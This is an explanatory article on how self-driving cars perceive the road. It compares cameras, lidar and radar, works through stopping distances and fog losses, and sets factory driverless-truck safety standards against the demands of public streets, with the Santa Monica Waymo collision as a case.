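# Sensor redundancy and robust perception in self-driving cars on public roads

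## How does a self-driving car perceive the road?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software needs current information about where the lane runs, which people and objects are nearby, how they are moving, and what colour the traffic light shows. Perception is the part of the system that produces this information from sensor readings. The usual sensors are cameras, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and radar (which measures distance and speed with reflected radio waves). Each works badly in some conditions where another works well, and engineers have argued for years about how many kinds a safe car needs.

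Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, combines cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla relies on cameras alone, as the technology journalist Jacobs reported in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*. This lowers the cost of each car.

### One pedestrian at dusk

A car is travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) down a street of parked vans, shortly after sunset. Twenty-five metres ahead, a woman in a dark coat steps out from between two vans. On a dry road, with firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 13 metres to stop once the brakes bite. If the brakes bite half a second after her first step, the car covers another 7 metres before slowing and stops with about 5 metres to spare. If they bite a second and a half after it, the car hits her at roughly 24 miles an hour. To stop before reaching her, the car has to process its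 sensor data and start braking within about 0.9 seconds of her first step.

The computer starts from raw measurements. Many times a second, a camera supplies a grid of brightness and colour values. Lidar supplies a cloud of points with a distance for each, and radar supplies a coarser set of echoes. At dusk the woman's dark coat reflects little light to the camera, so her pixels may differ only slightly from those of the van behind her. Errors can enter at this first stage, and they are hard to correct because software cannot recover from a camera image what the camera never recorded.

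The next step is detection. A neural network trained on many labelled examples searches the measurements for things it can classify. It gives each candidate a position, a label such as "pedestrian" or "van", and a score for how strong the match is. Suppose the woman scores 0.4 and the software discards anything below 0.5. The car then drives on as if the street were empty, even though the measurements contain her. This is a missed detection, a failure to report something that is there. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught her, but it would also let through more shadows, steam from manholes and human figures painted on vans. Reporting something that is not there is a false alarm. False alarms are also harmful, because the driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard for a cloud of steam. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers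 need a better network or better information, and the need for better information is one of the main reasons they add a second kind of sensor.

A single detection gives an object's position but not its direction of travel. Tracking finds the direction by linking successive detections of the same object, but noise in the position estimates makes this slow. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second moves 12 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If each position estimate can be off by 20 centimetres, two readings in a row are not enough to tell whether she is walking or standing still. After half a second she has moved 60 centimetres and her movement is clear, but the half-second in the example above has passed. If she goes behind a wing mirror and the software treats her as a new object when she reappears, it loses her history and has to start again. A good tracker can also make up for missed detections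 by carrying a person forward through a frame or two in which the detector missed her.

Prediction uses the track to estimate where the woman will be over the next few seconds. At 30 miles an hour the car will reach her position in 1.9 seconds. If she keeps walking, she will cover a little over 2 metres in that time and be directly in front of it. But people who step off a kerb often stop, look and step back, and if the software predicts that she will do this, the car will hold its speed. If she then keeps walking, the prediction will have been wrong even though the sensors and the detector handled her correctly. Planning then chooses a path and a speed based on the prediction, and the brakes carry out that choice.

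Waymo describes its system as working in four steps. It locates the car on a detailed map that the company made beforehand, perceives what is around the car, predicts what other road users may do, and plans a route through them. The software doesn't need a separate program for each step, though early systems often had one, with different modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* recounts how the company replaced that arrangement with fewer, larger models and added a separate safety system that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check relies on perception, so if perception misses a pedestrian, a path straight through her looks clear. Presumably for this reason, Waymo also lists independent collision-avoidance systems, which watch the road ahead and behind and can slow or stop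 the car when the primary system does not respond.

### A pedestrian in daylight

At half past eight on the clear morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes how she got out of a car queuing near the school and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. She reported minor injuries.

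By Waymo's account, the car's perception system worked. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as she began to emerge and was travelling at under 6 miles an hour when it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation hits her at about 14. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, the lower speed reduces that energy by more than four fifths. These figures come from Waymo. The investigators' preliminary account confirms the 17 miles an hour and the braking, but it gives no speed at contact and no finding on the cause. Waymo's comparison also seems to assume that the human driver starts at the same speed as the car, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have passed a school queue more slowly.

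Cameras and lidar cannot see through a Suburban, so adding another camera or lidar to the same roof would have helped little. Any large improvement had to come from predicting that a child might run out of the queue, as children do, and from the choice of speed.

### Broken parts and inadequate ones

A self-driving car can miss an object because something has broken, such as a cracked camera lens, a loose cable or an overheated chip. Engineers call this a fault. The car can also miss an object when every part works as designed but the result isn't good enough for the situation, as when a working camera fails to detect a person in a dark coat at dusk. This is called a performance limitation.

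The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without them. The ISO 26262 series covers faults. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the international standards organisation ISO, covers hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies". BSI, the British standards body, describes its subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". The software firm itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. The standard also covers gaps in the specification itself. If the designers assumed that people cross only at crossings, the software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous on a street where people cross anywhere.

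The distinction matters in practice because a car often detects its faults but mostly does not detect its limitations. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a lane-keeping feature that displays a warning and switches itself off when its camera malfunctions. It does not count a passing lapse in a driver-assistance feature as a system failure when the lapse comes from the feature's inherent design limits. A working camera can miss the woman in the dark coat without triggering a warning light.

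Redundancy means having more than one way to obtain the same safety-relevant information, so that one failure does not lose it. If lidar and radar both measure the distance to the woman, the car still has that distance when either sensor stops working. A second, identical camera beside the first helps if one lens cracks, but low sun dazzles both cameras at once. To handle low sun, the car needs diverse redundancy, meaning sensors that work on different physical principles. Waymo (2026) makes this argument for its newest cars, whose lidar and radar are meant to maintain perception where a camera's view is limited. The company's spare computer, second braking system and separate power supplies protect mainly against faults. They would not help if the software failed to recognise a hazard while every part was working.

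Even diverse sensors can back one another up only where their information overlaps. Lidar can confirm that a traffic light is hanging over the junction, but the car uses its cameras to detect that the light is red.

Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions differ from those it was designed or trained for. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on pictures of clear afternoons is robust to changes in light and weather if it works almost as reliably in drizzle after sunset. A car can have redundancy without much robustness. If three cameras feed a network trained on few images of people in dark coats at dusk, the network will probably miss the same pedestrian in all three views.

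### Who is driving?

When a car's sensors miss something, the outcome depends on whether a person is also watching the road. The term "self-driving" doesn't make clear whether someone is. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, avoids the term partly for that reason, and SAE International also discourages it. SAE instead sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere a human could drive). Most of the debate over sensors concerns two of these levels.

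At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises, which NHTSA summarises as "You Drive, You Monitor". The human has to watch for hazards because the system, by definition, recognises only some of them. If the software overlooks the woman at dusk, the person at the wheel is supposed to see her and brake. At Level 4, a driverless system does all the driving within stated limits and deals with its own failures, and the people on board are passengers. NHTSA's summary is "System Drives, You Ride". According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla runs some taxis without supervision but does not expect to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised before the second quarter of 2027.

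A car's automation level describes how its designers divided the driving between human and machine, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4, and a Level 2 system is still Level 2 however long it drives without a mistake.

A driverless car cannot rely on a human to take over, because its passenger may be in the back seat, asleep or unable to drive. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which began carrying the public in Dallas in November 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Even when someone can take over, there may not be enough time. A Level 3 system relies on a person who may look away but must take over on request. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, but the car in the example has only 1.9 seconds to respond to the woman.

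Driverless fleets employ remote assistants, who under SAE's definition advise the car but do not drive it. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to carry on. The car had correctly detected an object and needed help only to identify it. Such help suits a car that has already stopped. After the Santa Monica collision, the assistant, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

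A Level 4 system must therefore be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, whenever it cannot safely continue. Depending on the problem, the car may leave the traffic lanes first or stop where it is.

A Level 4 system is designed to work only within stated limits on roads, speeds, weather and time of day, which form its operational design domain. In October 2026, for example, Tesla's taxi service covered parts of six American metropolitan areas and kept mainly to low-speed routes, mostly avoiding highways. A narrow domain makes perception easier by leaving out the scenes the sensors handle worst, and a system restricted to daylight would never meet the woman at dusk. But a car can reach some of its limits in the middle of a trip, as when fog comes down or snow covers the lane markings. SAE expects a driverless system to monitor and enforce its own limits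 while it is driving, so the car must use the same sensors that the fog has just impaired to judge whether it can still perceive the road.

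## Why is a public road harder than a factory floor?

Driverless trucks have moved pallets around factories and warehouses for decades, and they typically detect people with one kind of sensor, a laser scanner. This works because the site's owner controls much of what a car has to handle through perception. The owner sets the speeds, decides who may walk there and can move a rack that blocks the view. On a public road, a car that relied on one kind of sensor would be exposed to all of that sensor's weaknesses.

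### How a factory truck avoids people

A typical driverless factory truck carries one to eight tonnes and has a top speed of 2 to 3 metres a second, according to *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026). Its scanner is a simple lidar that sweeps a laser beam in a horizontal plane above the floor. The truck's controller stores the outline of an area ahead, called the protective field, and stops the truck when the scanner detects anything inside it, whether a boot, a dropped glove or a stray pallet. Often a larger warning field surrounds the protective field, and anything there makes the truck slow down. The controller doesn't try to identify objects, so it can't ignore a pedestrian after giving her a low confidence score, such as 0.4.

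*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes fixed robot arms whose speed depends on d, the distance to the nearest person. The arm stops when d falls to d₀, the edge of the protective field, and runs at full speed when d is at least d₁, the edge of the warning field. In between, it runs at the fraction (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀) of full speed. With the edges at 1 and 3 metres, the arm runs at half speed when the nearest worker is 2 metres away. The engineers found this straight-line rule sufficient, and a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing.

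ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), sets the international rules for driverless trucks. The main requirement is that a truck must stop before it or its load touches a stationary person, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland's guide to the previous edition, *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). The older European rule required only a detector that sent a stop signal, so a truck with poor brakes could comply. Testers check detection with an upright cylinder 200 millimetres across and 600 high, and a thinner one laid on the floor to represent a fallen person, according to the vendor Fabrico. The protective field may change with the truck's speed and load, according to the standard's text as cited in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2023).

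Person detection and brake control must both reach Performance Level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for machine controls. It allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The grade covers faults, such as a dead scanner or a stuck relay, but mostly leaves out performance limitations, such as a flat scanner beam near the floor that passes under an overhanging load.

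Sometimes a truck has to move without responding to its scanner, for instance to push its forks under a pallet. In the layout that TÜV Rheinland reproduces, the truck may then move at no more than 0.3 metres a second, and the floor needs markings or other extra warnings. At that speed it can stop in about 20 centimetres.

The ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks has about two pages on detecting people in the truck's path and ten on preparing the site. With detection switched on, a truck may travel at its rated speed where it has more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead. A site can also have confined zones, which are enclosed to keep people out. The standard does not cover the added hazards of public roads, public areas or extreme climates. Its American counterpart, ANSI/ITSDF's *Safety Standard for Driverless, Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* (2024), also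 covers human-driven trucks that were later automated.

The word "stationary" limits the main requirement. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck, or step sideways into its path, as outside the standard's scope. No detector could protect all of them, because a vehicle that stays on its path will hit an obstacle that appears inside its stop zone, according to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017). The factory standard leaves out cases like that of the girl in Santa Monica, who stepped into a car's path at short range, but the designers of a car for city streets have to plan for them.

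### Stopping distances

A vehicle's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by its computer's reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. The table uses a reaction time of half a second for every vehicle. It uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared for the cars and 1 for the trucks, which is gentle enough to keep a load in place.

| Vehicle and speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Time to stop |
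|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory truck, 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.1 m | 1.9 m | 2.0 s |
| Factory truck, 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 3.5 s |
| Car, 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 6.7 m | 15 m | 22 m | 2.7 s |
| Car, 70 mph (31.3 m/s) | 15.7 m | 81.6 m | 97 m | 5.7 s |

The car at 70 miles an hour is about 21 times as fast as the slower truck and needs about 50 times the distance to stop, even with much harder braking. Its sensors must therefore find a person about 97 metres away. A person half a metre wide spans roughly 15 degrees of the view at 1.9 metres, the truck's stopping distance, but only 0.3 degrees at 97 metres, which is less than the width of the full moon.

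The times in the last column show how far ahead the software has to predict. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers nearly 7 metres while the fast car stops, so a person standing two lanes away could be in front of it by then. The faster truck takes longer to stop than the city car, but it moves at 3 metres a second, a jogging pace, so a person in the open can often step aside or survive being hit. The main danger from the truck is being crushed against a wall, which is presumably one reason for the clearance rules. A car that fails to brake hits a pedestrian at more than four times the truck's speed.

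### The factory rule on a street

Suppose a car had a protective field 22 metres long and wide enough to cover the kerbs, and was programmed to stop for anything inside it. On a two-lane street, it would stop for every oncoming car and parked van. If the field covered only the car's own lane, the car could drive, but it would not react to a woman between the vans until she was already in front of it.

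To drive normally and still protect pedestrians, a self-driving car has to treat an oncoming car differently from a pedestrian at the same distance. It has to judge that the oncoming car will probably stay in its lane and that the pedestrian may step off the kerb. It also has to recognise a red light, a lane closure and a police officer's raised hand, which a factory truck's protective field can't do. The car can get any of these judgements wrong, while the factory truck doesn't have to make them.

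A factory can also train people on its specific hazards, and ISO's vocabulary calls someone with this training an "authorized person". A street is open to small children, drunk people, dogs and delivery riders going the wrong way. A factory manager who finds a blind corner can put up a mirror or introduce a one-way rule the same afternoon, but a taxi company cannot trim a private hedge that blocks its cars' view. Lighting in a factory stays roughly constant and the roof keeps out rain. For indoor trucks, the standard's normal conditions run from 5 to 40°C, and a designer who goes beyond them has to assess the risks separately. A car on an ordinary commute may encounter low sun, wet asphalt and darkness within an hour.

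A factory truck stops whenever its perception is uncertain, but stopping is only sometimes safe on a public road. Zhang and colleagues describe an overly cautious warehouse robot that stops for workers who are far away and so delivers its packages late. On a motorway, a driver approaching a stopped car at 70 miles an hour needs nearly 130 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of a second and a half. The designer of a factory truck can therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one missed detection, while the designer of a car has to keep both rare.

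### Rare situations

Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate of nearly 4 million miles a week, the fleet meets a once-in-a-million-miles event, perhaps a mattress sliding off a van or a loose horse on a dual carriageway, about four times a week. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet one about every 77 years.

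There are also many kinds of rare event. If a thousand kinds each occur once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average, and the fleet meets nearly 4,000 a week. A system that handles only ordinary traffic will fail often, even though each failure seems like a fluke.

Experience helps with the kinds of event that Waymo's fleet has already met, but some kinds are so rare that it may not have met them in its 271 million miles. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles would happen 2.7 times on average over that distance, and the probability that it has never happened is e^−2.7, or about 7%. If there are 500 such kinds of event, around 33 of them have yet to happen to any Waymo car.

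Waymo tests its software in simulation, where the other traffic reacts to what the car does. In a replay of recorded data, the other cars would not react if the simulated car swerved. The company runs tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers can use simulation to try a dangerous lane change thousands of times without risk, but a simulator can miss a hazard that its designers did not think of and that nothing in its data points to.

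Factory trucks have far less exposure than cars on public roads. A truck that runs at 1.5 metres a second for 16 hours a day covers about 54 miles, so a fleet of 20 takes two and a half years to reach a million miles. Most of those miles are along the same few aisles. After a near miss, the manager can often remove the cause so the same situation does not recur.

### What a 96% success rate measures

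*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) describes its factory trial, in which Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and set them in trays in the order each car needed, correcting any gaps itself. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot test.

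Waymo's record of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, can't be compared directly with the robot's success rate. The robot's figure is the share of its work that succeeded, and a failure may mean a bracket in the wrong place, which someone can fix. Waymo's figure is the number of injury crashes divided by the miles driven, and each mile involves a great many separate judgements.

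On the road, the nearest equivalent to the robot's 96% is the share of trips that a self-driving taxi finishes without help. A taxi that gave up on four trips in a hundred and parked safely each time would annoy its customers but hurt no one. In a factory, separate safety functions such as the scanner usually protect people, so a robot can do its job badly and still be safe to stand near. A car has no such separation, because it needs to recognise people both to make progress and to avoid killing them.

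Suppose a car passes ten pedestrians a mile who are close enough to matter, and that one in every hundred it misses is injured. A system that missed 4% of them would injure 4,000 people in a million miles. To stay at 0.67 injuries per million miles, it could miss only about one pedestrian in 150,000, even if it caused no other injuries. These inputs are guesses, but even if the result is off by a factor of a hundred, the system would still need to detect far more than 96% of pedestrians.

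According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, DeepMind director Kanishka Rao said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, and Parada stressed that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a robot that can do many tasks. A factory can choose accuracy by giving the robot one job. A car needs both, since the same software must handle an empty street and a loose horse. The robot's model also runs on cloud servers, which delays each command. During a delay of a tenth of a second, a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 3 metres.

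### Building sites, mines and untidy warehouses

Many workplaces lie between an orderly factory and a busy road. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites. Its software groups lidar points into clusters without needing to identify the objects, tracks the clusters, and triggers an emergency brake when one overlaps the space the forklift is about to sweep through. Its designers chose to have the forklift stand still rather than plan a route around the obstacle. Working outdoors makes sensing harder, but the forklift can still stop for obstacles as a factory machine would, because no traffic is coming up behind it at 70 miles an hour.

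Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines work in conditions closer to those on a road. They weigh hundreds of tonnes when loaded, work through dust and darkness, and can drive about as fast as city traffic. Mines reduce the risk by controlling access. Other vehicles need permission to enter the trucks' area and carry equipment that reports their position, so the trucks can locate them even when their own sensors cannot detect them. Many automated container terminals fence people out of the area where driverless vehicles run. Neither method would work on a public street, because pedestrians do not carry transponders and the public has a right to be there.

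Ordinary warehouses best support the objection that factories are messy too. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* notes that most driverless trucks share their routes with pedestrians and manually driven forklifts. Pallets stick out into aisles, and workers step out from behind racks. Zhang and colleagues treat such a warehouse as an open system whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict during design. They propose a continuously updated simulation that adjusts the robots' rules during operation.

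Warehouses can be disorderly too. A worker who steps out in front of a truck gets only limited protection from the safety standard and relies on training, floor markings and the truck's low speed. But disorder in a warehouse mostly causes delays, because the truck stops more often. If the delays become expensive, the owner can slow the truck down, reroute it or close the aisle to people, giving up output for safety until the disorder is manageable. A car in traffic has much less room to do this because other people set the pace of the road.

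### Maps and service areas

Robotaxi companies recover some of the factory owner's control by choosing where they drive. Waymo treats its detailed map as one more input alongside the sensors. With kerbs, lanes and traffic lights already mapped, the computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign, and the map is still available when visibility is poor. According to El Español, cars with human drivers map new cities before any driverless service starts. This is a little like preparing a factory site, except that the company cannot improve the streets it maps, and the map cannot show recent changes such as a flood that began an hour ago.

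The other control is the service area. A company can leave out a junction that its cars handle badly, as a factory manager can close an aisle. But service areas are many times larger than any factory, and they keep growing. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, lists areas from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas and Houston to more than 900 in Phoenix, with Waymo operating in 13 metropolitan regions at the start of September 2026. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Each extension brings in streets that the company could previously avoid.

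Inside the boundary, a robotaxi can still use one factory control, which is to limit its speed. With the same reaction time and braking as in the table, a car needs about 8.6 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, and 3.9 metres from 10 miles an hour. A company could have its cars slow to 10 miles an hour past every school queue, and at the right times of day that may be worth the delay. On a motorway, a car moving that slowly would be in the way of drivers who need 130 metres to stop.

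## What does each sensor measure, and when does it fail?

A car travelling at 70 miles an hour has to detect a pedestrian about 97 metres ahead to stop in time. At that distance, cameras, lidar and radar provide very different amounts of detail. The research car that recorded the Boreas driving dataset carries all three, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists their specifications. A pedestrian 100 metres away fills about 7 by 24 pixels of the car's camera image. The lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.1 degrees apart vertically, so they place one or two columns of about ten points on the same person. The radar beam is 0.9 degrees wide, or 1.6 metres at that distance, so the radar may merge the pedestrian with someone walking alongside.

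The camera does not measure distance. Lidar typically measures it to within a few centimetres, and this radar sorts its echoes into distance steps of 6 centimetres.

### Cameras

A camera records light that reaches it from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and adds up the light that arrives during a short exposure. A processor then combines neighbouring pixels into a colour picture. Of the three sensors, only the camera reliably captures colours and the text on road signs.

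Software has to infer distance from a camera image. An object's height in pixels equals its real height multiplied by the lens's focal length (in pixels) and divided by its distance. The Boreas camera has a focal length of about 1,430 pixels, so a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 35 metres are both about 49 pixels tall. The software has to tell them apart by other clues, such as body proportions or the point where the feet meet the road. At 97 metres the adult is only 25 pixels tall, and a one-pixel error in measured height changes the estimated distance by about 4 metres.

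Two side-by-side cameras can estimate distance from the shift between their images, but the error grows with the square of the distance. With the cameras 30 centimetres apart, a half-pixel error in the shift puts the estimate out by about 3 metres at 50 metres and nearly 12 metres at 100. Neural networks combine this shift with other clues and often estimate distance well. The result is still an estimate, because a camera "cannot physically provide range measurements", according to *DeeperRadar* (2026), a paper on designing radars to work with cameras.

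Camera images are noisier in the dark because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 between exposures, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. If a pedestrian's coat is 5% darker than the van behind her, the difference is clear in the first case but smaller than the noise in the second. Averaging over many pixels recovers some of the difference, but a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image, since a car moving at 30 miles an hour travels 45 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

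Glare occurs when too much light reaches the camera. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once light from a low sun fills it, the pixel records white regardless of what is in front of the camera. Light also scatters inside the lens and washes out the surrounding pixels.

Raindrops, mud, insects and condensation can collect on a camera's lens, where a spot a few millimetres across can blur or hide a whole vehicle because it is so close to the camera.

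### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) gives the formula as R = c × t / 2, where R is the distance, c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A pulse takes about a third of a millionth of a second to reach an object 50 metres away and return. A timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, so accuracy of 2 centimetres requires timing to within about an eighth of a billionth of a second.

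Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well at night. In daytime it has to distinguish its echo from fluctuations in reflected sunlight. In Guo's model, the detector registers an echo only when the signal reaches five times the size of these fluctuations, so that sunlight alone triggers it in fewer than three of every ten million comparisons. Guo defines a lidar's maximum range as the distance at which the echo just reaches this threshold, where the lidar detects the target only half the time. Manufacturers measure range differently, so their advertised figures are hard to compare.

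The strength of a lidar echo is proportional to the target's reflectivity and, once the beam has spread, falls with the square of the distance. Lidar therefore has a shorter range for a dark coat than for a light one. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) gives the range of two Velodyne lidars as 120 metres for a target that reflects 80% of the light and 50 metres for one that reflects 10%. Wet asphalt also sends little laser light back, so patches of road go missing from the point cloud.

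Most car lidars send out pulses of light. A newer type sends a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, and calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing and returning light. Sunlight and other cars' lidars do not disturb it, and unlike pulsed lidar, it can measure speed directly.

### Light in fog

Fog droplets scatter light, which weakens both cameras and lidar. The share of light that gets through over a distance R is e^(−αR), where α is higher in denser fog. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), which added artificial fog to simulated drives, defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. This makes α equal to ln 20 (about 3) divided by the visibility, or about 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 metres.

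Fog with an extinction coefficient α of 0.03 per metre lets through a fraction e^(−αR) of light over a distance R. Light from a pedestrian 50 metres away crosses the fog once to reach the camera, so e^(−1.5), or 22%, gets through. The fog also scatters daylight into the camera, and the pedestrian's contrast drops to 22% of its clear-air value. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo returns with e^(−2αR) of its clear-air strength, which is e^(−3), or 5%.

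| Visibility | Contrast left in the camera image at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Lidar range for a dark target (50 m in clear air) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 41% | 17% | 29 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 24 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | 17 m |

The last column combines the loss in fog with the weakening of the echo over distance, for a lidar that can just detect a 10% reflective target at 50 metres in clear air. A car at 30 miles an hour needs 22 metres to stop, so by this calculation it can just stop for a person in a dark coat when visibility is 100 metres, but not when it is 50 metres.

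Measurements roughly agree with the formula. Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, by having a person move a panel of 90% reflectivity away from them. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars lost the panel well short of 25 metres. The formula gives about 22 metres for a lidar that can detect a bright panel at 120 metres in clear air. The panel had become wet, which may have made it shinier, so the lidars might have lost a dry panel at a shorter distance.

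The lidars also produced a cloud of false points around the car, where droplets close to the sensor had reflected the pulse. Software can remove some of these points by keeping the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, since an echo from the fog usually arrives before one from the object behind it. In the chamber, the last echoes matched the clear-weather scene better than the strongest echoes did.

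A stronger laser only partly solves lidar's problems in fog. Car lidars already operate close to the eye-safety limit, and the higher power settings overloaded the detector in clear air. Changing the laser's wavelength may not help. Bijelic and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which fog with visibility below 500 metres weakened light by about the same amount at wavelengths from 600 to 1,500 nanometres.

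Panwar and colleagues rank cameras as the sensor that fog degrades most, even though lidar loses more light. This is probably because a lidar can recognise a faint echo by its arrival time, while a camera pixel records the fog's glow and the light from a pedestrian together.

### Lidar and reflective signs

Very bright echoes cause a different error, called blooming. Road signs, number plates, safety vests and traffic cones contain material that sends light straight back to its source. Some of this light bounces around inside the lidar and reaches detectors meant to receive light from other parts of the scene.

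*Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangerous errors that can occur even when a lidar is working properly. An overhead motorway sign can produce a phantom wall that makes the car brake (a false alarm), and a stop sign can hide a child standing beneath it (a missed detection).

Newer lidars are more prone to blooming. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a spinning lidar common in older research, had its detectors in two groups behind separate lenses and fired only one detector per group at a time, partly to prevent blooming. Compact solid-state lidars place a dense grid of detectors behind one shared lens, as a camera does. They are cheaper and have fewer moving parts, but light can spread across much of the grid. Many widely used public datasets come from the older designs and contain little glare, so a detection network can score well on them without being trained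 or tested on phantom walls.

Gump and colleagues measured how one commercial lidar spreads light internally and used the result to predict how much glare each detector should receive. Their software discards echoes that glare alone could explain. In their tests, it removed most of the phantom points and kept the real objects. The software has to run before the lidar assembles its point cloud, because by then a phantom point can look more certain than the real object behind it.

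### Radar

Car radars use radio frequencies of 76 to 81 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. They are good at separating objects at different distances. The smallest gap they can detect is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the signal's bandwidth. This is 1 metre for a bandwidth of 150 megahertz and 15 centimetres for 1 gigahertz.

Radar is particularly good at measuring speed. An approaching object raises the frequency of the radar's echo (the Doppler effect), by about 510 hertz for each metre per second at 77 gigahertz. The radar can measure this shift within a small fraction of a second, much sooner than a tracker can work out the speed from successive positions.

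But radar measures only the part of an object's motion that is directly towards or away from the sensor. Suppose the woman from the dusk example is 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, walking across the road at 1.2 metres a second. Her walking shortens her distance from the radar by only about 0.1 metres a second. Her swinging arms and legs produce some faster echoes, but the echoes from the rest of her body show almost the same speed as those from a parked van.

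Parked vans, signs, manhole covers and bridges all return radar echoes that match the car's own speed. Engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter. Many older car radars cannot measure height, so they cannot tell a bridge from a lorry that has stopped beneath it. To keep cars from braking at every bridge, designers often had the software ignore stationary echoes, so it could also ignore the lorry.

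Radar is also poor at telling directions apart. Its beam width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna array, or aperture. A 77-gigahertz radar with a 10-centimetre aperture has a beam width of 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees. At a distance of 100 metres, this blurs an object across about 4 metres, which is wider than most traffic lanes.

Designers can narrow the beam without a bigger radar by using several transmitters whose signals the receivers can tell apart. Each pairing of a transmitter and a receiver then acts as one antenna in a larger virtual array. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies this principle in a simulated car radar. The virtual array can be up to twice as wide as the real one, which roughly halves the blur. Consistent with this, *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation*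 (2022) gives a figure of 1 degree for advanced radars with a 10-centimetre aperture. Even at 1 degree, the blur is 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres.

Radar can merge two pedestrians into one detection even at short range. *Self-Supervised Learning for Enhancing Angular Resolution in Automotive MIMO Radars* (2023) reports an experiment in which two people walked about a metre apart towards a radar with 44 virtual antennas. The radar began to merge them beyond about 15 metres and could not separate them at all beyond 25. With the usual antenna spacing of half a wavelength, the beam would be 2.6 degrees wide, or 1 metre across at 22 metres.

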